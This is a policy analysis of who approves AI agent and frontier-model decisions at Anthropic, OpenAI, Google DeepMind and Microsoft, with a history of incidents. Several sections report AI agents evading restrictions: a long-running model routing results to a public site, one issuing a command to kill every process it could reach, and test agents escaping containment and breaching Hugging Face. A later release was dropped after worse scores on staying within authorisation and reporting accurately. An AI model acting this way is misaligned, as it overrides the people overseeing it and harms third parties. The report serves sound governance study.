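Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework makes senior decision-makers responsible for setting the goals and the areas in which agents may work, product teams for designing and testing the agents and their controls, security staff for setting baseline protections, and users for using the agents properly. It also advises companies to choose checkpoints at which an agent must wait for a person, such as before an irreversible action, and to audit whether this oversight works. Anthropic's experiment supports such audits, because a log of approved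 requests would have looked the same whether or not the testers had read the requests.

The framework's rule of thumb is that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. This is sensible, but it wouldn't have prevented the interruption at AWS, where the agent reportedly had the same access as the engineer. For agents that act on live systems, it's better to treat the user's access as the maximum and start the agent with much less.

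In the United States, NIST has gone into more technical detail. Besides adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI agents, it published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation in February 2026. In it, NIST asks how to apply "least privilege", the principle that a program gets only the access it needs, to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. It also asks how to tie an agent's identity to a human's, so that a company can trace who authorised an action. Good answers would make it much easier to find out who granted the permissions in a case like the one at AWS.

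NIST's questions are mainly about how to enforce and record a decision, while Singapore's framework gives more guidance on who should make it. But dividing up responsibilities does not settle who makes the final decision when a product team wants to widen an agent's access and the security staff object. A company has to settle that itself, preferably before the first such request. At AWS, doing so could have meant giving Kiro its own role without permission to delete anything in production. An engineer who wanted Kiro to rebuild Cost Explorer would then have had to ask the team responsible for the service for that permission, and could have explained why the agent needed to delete the service first.

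## Written decision rights at frontier AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published rules on who makes the final decision about their most dangerous models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a safety officer decide together. The chief executive or a designee decides at OpenAI. Both companies let other people advise and object, and give their boards some power to intervene.

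These rules deal with catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon or sabotages its developer's research. They aren't meant for decisions like setting an agent's refund limit. Most of them impose stricter requirements once a model's test results cross a capability threshold. But the decisions that follow are about authority, because releasing a model or letting it do research inside the company allows it to act in many places at once.

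### Anthropic's two approvers

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers what its models can do, how the company guards against harm, and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. Each report goes through four steps:

1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write a draft.
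2. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and usually trusted outsiders do too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and which development or deployment plans may go ahead.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

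Normally, then, the board and the Trust hear about a decision after the other two have made it.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, also approves relevant development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts and decides what the policy means. Anthropic doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. The natural reading is that both must agree, which would give the officer a veto. But the policy has no rule on who can appoint or dismiss the officer. It bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in Anthropic but doesn't bar the officer from owning shares. A rule like JPMorgan's, which requires a board committee to agree before anyone can fire the chief risk officer, would make the veto more credible.

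The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report if "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Suppose Anthropic found that a model would substantially help people build biological weapons, but three competitors already sold models that were just as helpful. The absolute risk would be high, but the marginal risk, meaning the risk Anthropic added, might be low. A company under commercial pressure will find it attractive to argue that its model adds little risk, so it makes sense to require more approvers when a decision relies on that argument.

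The requirement has two weak points. First, somebody has to judge whether the argument played a "major role", and questions of interpretation go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose decision would otherwise be final. Second, the Trust's approval applies to a report, and Anthropic doesn't publish a new report with each release, so customers may already be using the model by the time the Trust votes.

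### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust's greatest power is over the board. According to Anthropic's *S-1*, its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, the Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. After the sale, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

The Trust hasn't always used this power. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), counted seven board seats in October. The Trust was entitled to fill four of them, and one of those four was vacant. If the six sitting directors split evenly, the chief executive breaks the tie. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves "in consultation with" the Trust. With a seat empty, the chief executive could therefore propose a weaker rule and cast the deciding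 vote for it, which the Trust could prevent by filling the seat.

Since April 2026, the Trust has also had the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). The current policy also requires an external review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The Trust can decide by itself that the public version omits such information, even if the chief executive disagrees. It can't decide that a model is highly capable, because that depends on whether Anthropic concludes that the model has crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

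Reviewers receive everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, but they can't block anything. Anthropic gives them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, so the trustees could vote before the review is finished. Anthropic hopes to have reviews completed first and may later require it.

Even without a veto, a reviewer can change what outsiders know. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, in large part because AI is doing the research. In its August 2026 report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted text and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. Both statements can be true, but 1.97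 is much closer to the threshold than "less than two" suggests. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. METR had seen some of the company's forecasts but couldn't publish them.

Critics doubt that the Trust is an effective check. An older post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and long term benefit*, complained that the Trust had appointed only one director when it could have appointed three. It has since appointed three. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the share structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, and describes the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic lists AI safety among the trustees' areas of expertise. The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls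 powerful AI?*, its members in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives this committee no role of its own.

### OpenAI's advisory group

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test whether a model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If it does, they write a second report on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find that the safeguards aren't good enough.

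"OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions. Leadership can reject the group's recommendations, and it can decide without the group's participation because the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who settles any disagreement among them. If a member recommends against several launches in a row, Leadership can decline to reappoint that member and so avoid having to override them again.

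The group does have one decision right, which is to decide whether the framework covers a model when that's unclear. This matters because OpenAI applies the framework to some changes in how it offers an existing model, such as significant new features that mean the old safety report no longer reasonably applies. Under the same rule, Boeing would have reopened its hazard assessment when MCAS's limit rose. Because the group decides unclear cases, the person who wants a change doesn't decide whether it needs review.

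Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI calls for several people to approve changes to its critical infrastructure and for separation of duties in access to its systems, but it applies neither principle to the decision to launch a High-capability model, which one person can make. OpenAI documents the group's reasoning, lets employees ask for a summary and promises to publish its own reasons for major deployments. It doesn't promise to disclose when leadership overrides the group, so outsiders can't count how often that happens.

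OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, leaves these roles unchanged. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment.

### Can OpenAI's board committee stop a release?

OpenAI's two frameworks don't make the Safety and Security Committee's authority clear. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, but the power to reverse a decision belongs to the board. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI presents material changes to the committee "for oversight".

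The committee's power to halt a release comes from agreements that OpenAI made in October 2025 with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to be satisfied before it could restructure. The agreements let the committee halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release, and also let it require lesser safety measures. On safety and security questions, the for-profit company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. The agreements also give outside officials a basis for objecting if OpenAI weakens the committee.

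The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI signed the agreements, the committee had four members: its chair, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. The chair may attend the company's board meetings but can't sit on the board. The other three sat on the boards of both the foundation and the company, so most of the people who could halt a launch were also responsible for the business planning it.

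The committee can veto a launch, but its approval isn't required, so the launch goes ahead if the committee is slow or doesn't hear of a problem. The veto would be much more useful if leadership had to notify the committee whenever it rejected the advisory group's recommendation, then wait a few days before launching. This rule would have little effect on ordinary launches.

### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

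The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on "safety cases", written arguments that a model's risks are acceptably low. Once a model reaches one of the company's capability thresholds, an internal governance body reviews the safety case before release. The framework doesn't name a person with the final say, so outsiders can't easily tell whom to hold responsible or whether anyone can overrule the reviewers.

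Microsoft is clearer about this. Its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, which shares its name with a later OpenAI document, gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for AI governance or their delegates. Staff must first send them the test results and a case that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft also subjects the process to its ordinary internal audit and board oversight. It had these functions long before it had frontier models, so its auditors may have more standing than those at a younger company.

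### When competitors have weaker safeguards

In an April 2025 clause, OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release, judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the competitor and share information to back this up.

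These conditions are stricter than a general appeal to competition, and the public acknowledgement would let critics respond. But the minimum level of protection then depends on the least careful company able to build such a model. Small increases in risk also add up. Suppose a competitor's unguarded model leads to 100 serious cyberattacks a year, and each further unguarded model adds five. Six other developers could each call five a small increase, but together they would add 30 attacks a year.

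The reasoning is more convincing for some risks than for others. If terrorists can already get the same help from a competitor's model, OpenAI protects fewer people by refusing. But if an agent could sabotage OpenAI's own research, the danger comes from its access to OpenAI's systems, and a competitor's release doesn't make that access safer. The clause applies to all three of OpenAI's risk categories, including self-improvement, where the argument is weakest.

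In February 2026, Anthropic removed a commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

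Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations unless others do too. It argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If careful companies stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this hadn't happened yet. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

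In place of the old promise, Anthropic made three commitments that depend on what competitors do:

- If it has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their precautions.
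- If one competitor adopts a clearly better and affordable safeguard, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which may be the most likely situation. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases, and warns that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in.

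Critics disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. The older LessWrong post argued that the policy had never strictly required a pause, and its author didn't expect one. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, defends the company on related grounds, saying that it could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitments. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told TIME that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

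Painter's worry is more serious for decision rights. Under the old text, an employee who thought a launch was unsafe could point to a public promise and ask whether the company had kept it. The new text leaves more to the judgment of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so an employee who disagrees has to persuade them about the risk. American bank validators lost a similar advantage in April 2026.

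Anthropic's case depends on whether a careful company at the frontier makes the others more careful. There is some evidence that developers copy each other's rules. OpenAI notes in its framework that two of its safety reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track. But copying a document is easier than delaying a launch, and companies can also copy exceptions to the rules.

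Anthropic remained free to pause after removing the commitment, and said so explicitly in April. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. No commitment in the policy clearly required this pause, so the people who chose it can probably also end it.

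For appeals to competition, OpenAI sets conditions but leaves the decision with the same person, while Anthropic sets fewer conditions but requires two more bodies to agree. A company could reasonably combine OpenAI's conditions with Anthropic's extra approvers, who would then know what to check.

### How outsiders score the rules

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers. The researchers work with SaferAI, a French nonprofit that promotes AI risk management. They drew up 65 criteria from the practices of safety-critical industries and graded how fully each company's published text met them. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

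The scores for independent oversight were especially low. The median score for having an executive dedicated to managing risk was 0%, so at least seven of the twelve companies scored 0%. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit.

A score of zero means that the researchers found nothing relevant in the document. A large company could get a zero and still employ auditors whom its AI policy doesn't mention. A small company could also raise its score just by describing its practices more impressively. The criteria are based on the assumption that practices from fields like aviation and nuclear power suit AI developers, which is plausible but untested. No one has shown that companies with higher scores have fewer serious incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI have published new documents since they were scored, so their scores may be out of date.

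The low scores are still useful to outsiders. If a company won't publicly commit to having an independent auditor, outsiders have no commitment to cite when its auditor leaves and it doesn't appoint another.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called in 2026 for OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The institute publishes an AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade developers using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The experts know the field, but their grades are judgments, and a company that answers the survey fully can look better than an equally careful one that doesn't respond. The institute also wants AI development to slow down, so it has reason to favour more vetoes.

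Its recommendation addresses a real weakness but wouldn't achieve much by itself. Even if the group's advice became binding, leadership would still appoint the group's members every year and could choose people who rarely object. The board committee would also have to control those appointments. Alternatively, OpenAI could keep the override but require leadership to get the committee's consent for each use. The chief executive could still argue that the group was wrong, but the committee could refuse.

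### The case for leaving the final say with the chief executive

The best reason for letting a chief executive decide is that launching a model involves more than the risks a safety group studies. A model that is good at finding security flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and delaying it leaves hospitals and banks with those flaws for longer. A safety group, like other risk reviewers, may lean towards refusing. A chief executive hears from customers, security staff and governments as well as the safety group.

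Responsibility is also clearer when one person decides, as it is when a trading firm names one approver for an algorithm. One person can also act quickly if a model has to be withdrawn immediately. OpenAI's rule against a filibuster addresses a real problem, since a group that could block a launch by not meeting could veto it without giving reasons.

Against this, the chief executive has the most to gain from a launch, and the company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a launch would earn a company $2 billion but carries a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. (OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, or the death or grave injury of thousands of people.) The expected damage is

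0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion

which is more than the launch is worth. But if the company would go bankrupt after losing $150 billion, its own expected loss is only $1.5 billion, and the launch looks profitable. An honest chief executive who thinks mainly about the company would approve it. Requiring OpenAI's directors to put the mission first on safety questions is meant to correct this, and it works only if the directors learn of the decision in time.

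Most arguments for letting the chief executive decide are about speed, breadth and clear responsibility. They support letting one person stop a model immediately and having that person sign every approval. They support much less strongly letting the same person approve a launch the company's own experts consider unsafe, because such a launch can usually wait a few days for a second opinion.

### Models that the public never sees

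A developer can give a model a lot of authority without releasing it. Inside the company, the model may write code, run experiments, and help train and test its successors. In its policy, Anthropic identifies extensive use within major AI companies as the most likely near-term setting for serious sabotage by an AI system, because a model there could interfere with the evidence about its own safety. But the rules developed around releases and only partly cover internal deployment.

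| Rule | What it covers inside the company | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier ones, and any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research | Internal models that Anthropic judges not to add significant risk |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Significant agents that substantially advance what AI can do; any model at the Critical level, even during development | Smaller increases in an existing agent's access |
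| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Some internal use, for the risk that a model evades oversight | Other risks from internal use |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Large-scale use of models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research | Models below those thresholds |

Another problem is that the policy sets no deadline for Anthropic to determine whether an internal model is significantly riskier than those it has already analysed. Once it determines that a model is, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model can keep working in the meantime. Later Risk Reports discuss whether such decisions still seem reasonable. Anthropic also reviews models before internal deployment, and its *Risk Report* (2026) devotes a section to that review. The same report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude may well notice mistakes that people missed, but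 Anthropic warns that AI systems might manipulate the evidence when they do much of the analysis.

OpenAI asks for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cybersecurity capability. A model is rated High in self-improvement if it helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. For such a model, the corresponding guideline lists only security controls, which protect the model from theft but don't specify who may let it change OpenAI's training code.

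California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is the clearest law on AI developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe how they review their assessments before using a model extensively inside the company. Developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of these internal risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. A violation can cost up to $1 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size.

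California's law requires "internal governance practices" but lets each company choose who decides. The companies also keep their voluntary rules separate from their legal ones. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for California, and Anthropic uses a separate compliance document. An Anthropic chief executive who broke a promise in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy might therefore not have broken one that California can enforce.

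New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, so it probably won't change much about who approves internal use.

The duties in the EU AI Act depend mainly on whether a company has placed a model on the European market. According to a recital, which guides how courts read the law, a model used only for internal processes doesn't count as on the market if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that only does research could therefore fall outside the law until its developer sells it. Once a model is covered, many developers comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they should assess the model's risks throughout its life, including during development.

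The EU's code is also more specific than California's law about who is responsible for what. Developers who sign it must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the owners, and providing assurance that the risk management works. These roles resemble the three lines model with a board above it. For EU purposes, OpenAI has given the oversight role to the board of its Irish subsidiary. The code doesn't require the people who monitor a risk to have a veto over the people who own it.

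Anthropic's chief executive goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calling for legislation and describing voluntary steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". According to passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block the training or the internal use. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, expects disputes over how to judge the risks but supports this power because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the dangers of their own work.

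Amodei also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that maintaining a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the longer wait by about two months. Waiting would give reviewers time to examine a model before its developer depends on it. A chief executive who wanted to skip the wait would have to break a fixed rule, which colleagues could notice more easily than a lenient judgment about risk.

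## How sign-off has worked at frontier developers, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI's decisions are the easiest to follow, because the company published detailed accounts of its failures in 2026 and several former employees have described how the company works. Outsiders still usually learn which team acted and when, but not who gave final approval.

### Launches from 2022 to 2025

In 2022 Microsoft reportedly tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, then unreleased, in its Bing search engine in India. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review such models beforehand, but the board hadn't approved the test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, described the episode to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied the story, then acknowledged that Bing had run small tests without the board's prior review.

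OpenAI's directors apparently learned late about the test in India. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes an article in The Atlantic reporting that, before the directors briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, they had found that he "had not been forthcoming" about several issues, including a breach of the safety board's protocols. That breach was probably this test. The safety board could refuse a test only if someone asked it first, and Microsoft already had the model, so it could start without asking.

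OpenAI reviewed GPT-4o in a hurry before launching it in May 2024. Anonymous employees told the Washington Post that the company squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a date its leaders had chosen, and planned the launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. When leaders fix the date first, a reviewer who needs another week has to ask them to move the launch, which is much harder than asking for time when no date has been set.

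Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making AI systems behave as people intend, resigned the same month. He said safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He was describing several years, so his remark isn't evidence about the GPT-4o tests in particular.

According to FXStreet (2025), OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because users who had tried it responded well, even though some of the company's testers felt it was "slightly off". The update made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. OpenAI withdrew it after three days and admitted that launching it had been "the wrong call". The testers could only advise, and their only evidence against the users' approval was an impression. Users were also poor judges of this fault, since most people enjoy flattery.

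OpenAI was more cautious three months later with a model that anyone would have been able to download. Altman delayed it indefinitely for more safety work. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* explains that once the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are public, "they can't be pulled back". OpenAI therefore had good reason to demand more evidence before releasing this model than before releasing the GPT-4o update, which it could withdraw in three days.

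### A long-running model inside OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI let a limited number of staff use a model that can work on one problem for very long periods without help. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes what went wrong. In one case, staff had told the model to share its results only on the company's internal chat. Earlier models had given up when their restrictions blocked them, but this one spent an hour finding a way around them. It then posted its results on a public website, as the general instructions for the task suggested.

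OpenAI paused access after several incidents of this kind. Before restoring limited access, it wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something nobody would approve. The company doesn't say who allowed the first use, ordered the pause or ended it.

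The evidence for restoring access was reasonable but limited. OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. But the company had designed the safeguards for these kinds of incident, so the replays couldn't show how well they would handle a new kind. OpenAI judged every action the safeguards missed to be of low severity. One was a command to shut down every process the model could reach on its machine, which did no harm because it timed out. That rating is harder to justify if severity includes harm that nearly happened.

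When OpenAI's monitor pauses a session, it alerts the user, who may continue the session after judging that the alarm was false. The user knows the task best, but also wants the model to finish it. A trading firm in the EU can't let the trader decide whether a blocked order goes ahead, because its risk function has to verify the request. OpenAI could similarly send the more serious alarms to someone outside the project.

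The company reported no serious circumvention in the weeks after it restored access. It published that statement on the day it discovered that agents in another part of the company had probably broken into Hugging Face.

### Who could have stopped the Hugging Face tests

In July 2026, agents taking an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability escaped their closed environment, worked together, and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had left off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no launch review would have covered it.

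OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that staff had several chances to intervene:

| Date in 2026 | Who knew what | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw the first signs of the problem | Training continued |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to the hacking test | They advised that nobody needed to stop it |
| 5–7 July | Responders found a serious compromise of an internal service, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise that the agents were cooperating | Staff took the service offline and closed the known gaps, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
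| 19–20 July | Responders investigated a new alert and connected it to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the hacking test |
| 25 July | Executives were receiving regular reports | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model |

The on-call staff's advice effectively decided the matter on 27 June, and the test continued for another 23 days. Their mistake is understandable, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an alert may seem to confirm that the test is working. They needed a rule to stop the test if the system hacked anything other than its assigned target.

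The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, although the people who made it may not have known enough to see why. Staff had closed the gaps they knew about, and the agents found another the next day. Closing gaps would have been enough to fix one faulty service, but if the agents were cooperating to find a way out, OpenAI also needed evidence that they would stop looking or that the environment could contain them. An internal team had seen signs of such behavior in May, and it is unclear why its observations didn't reach the leaders. Boeing's chief project engineer similarly approved the larger MCAS limit without knowing what engineers further down had already asked about.

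OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. It didn't learn of its role in the breach until a week after it happened, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the company often ran many evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. They also said the evaluations ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default, as The Decoder reports. OpenAI later confirmed that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs. It therefore monitored its staff's use of a model more closely than a test with the safeguards off.

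An outside tester reacted much faster to a similar problem. On 28 July the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) detected unusual activity by OpenAI models it was evaluating. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the evaluations and contained the activity within about an hour. It had the advantage of already knowing about the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier. It also had no product schedule to protect, though it's unclear from this comparison how much that mattered.

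OpenAI accepts that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, and says it is separately reviewing how it handles such incidents. It asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of events from 7 to 13 July, so they could study how the agents behaved during the attack but not why staff let the test continue in June. Investigators may learn more. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

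### Pauses after the breach

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered.

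Under a new rule in the same document, the monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The uncertain case that continued in June would have been paused under this rule. The rule probably makes commercial sense too, because a two-week pause lasts as long as 112 unnecessary three-hour stops, and a false alarm would normally stop only one run. But OpenAI doesn't specify whose decision stands if the research team wants to continue and the security team doesn't.

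The rule soon applied to a real incident, when an agent in training got around its internet restrictions on 20 September. According to a Chinese state television report, 吴's *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, but they ended the run only after two and a half hours. That is much less than 23 days, but five times the 30 minutes the rule allows. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds in its headline that the "kill switch failed". OpenAI called the incident less serious than the earlier ones and won't restart that run, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

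Later that week OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites over the summer. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company will resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Outsiders have little to check, because OpenAI decides both which safeguards it needs and when it is confident.

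OpenAI also delayed one release and cancelled another. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that Astra, its next model, had "critical" hacking ability, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). It released GPT-6 Astra 27 days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model had reached the Critical level and says the company had significantly strengthened its protections. The company's framework calls for delaying a model until its safeguards are ready, so the short delay doesn't show that the review was careless. It also doesn't show that the safeguards were good enough.

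The clearest refusal came in late September, when OpenAI dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, explained that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the limits of what people had authorised and one of whether it reported its actions accurately. Both bear directly on how much authority a model should have, so a model that does worse on them shouldn't automatically inherit its predecessor's permissions, even if it is more capable.

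### The Preparedness team

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed this, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Both sides agree about much of the new arrangement. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), separate leaders now handle biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI says that they and the leader for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. The team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, has moved to work on AI that improves itself.

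The dispute is about who prepares the evidence for OpenAI's chief executive or a designee, who still makes the final decision under the company's framework. Specialists who sit with the engineers may notice problems earlier, and a central team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on. But specialists inside product or research teams are more likely to share their colleagues' deadlines.

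The Hugging Face incident supports having someone collect warnings from across the company, because one team had seen signs that the leaders later lacked. But it happened while the Preparedness team still had its old form, so keeping the team wouldn't have been enough. The more useful questions are whether anyone in the new structure must receive every serious alert, and whether that person can stop a run without asking the team that owns it.

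### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. On 3 October, he announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned after three and a half years because the company's culture was "broken". He wrote that it was failing to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next" (Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026)).

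Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and improving their safeguards as problems appear. He argued that it "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI had drawn almost the opposite lesson in July, when it wrote that the trouble with its long-running model "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". OpenAI's argument is convincing for a model with a few closely watched users, whose access the company can withdraw, but much weaker when the first failure harms another company.

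He also criticised the reviewers' experience. In three and a half years he had met no colleague who had kept aircraft flying safely or run a nuclear reactor, according to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese summary of the essay. He wanted AI companies to plan as slowly as nuclear plants do, with enough layers of backup that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI seems to have lacked that backup on 27 June, when the on-call staff misjudged the alert.

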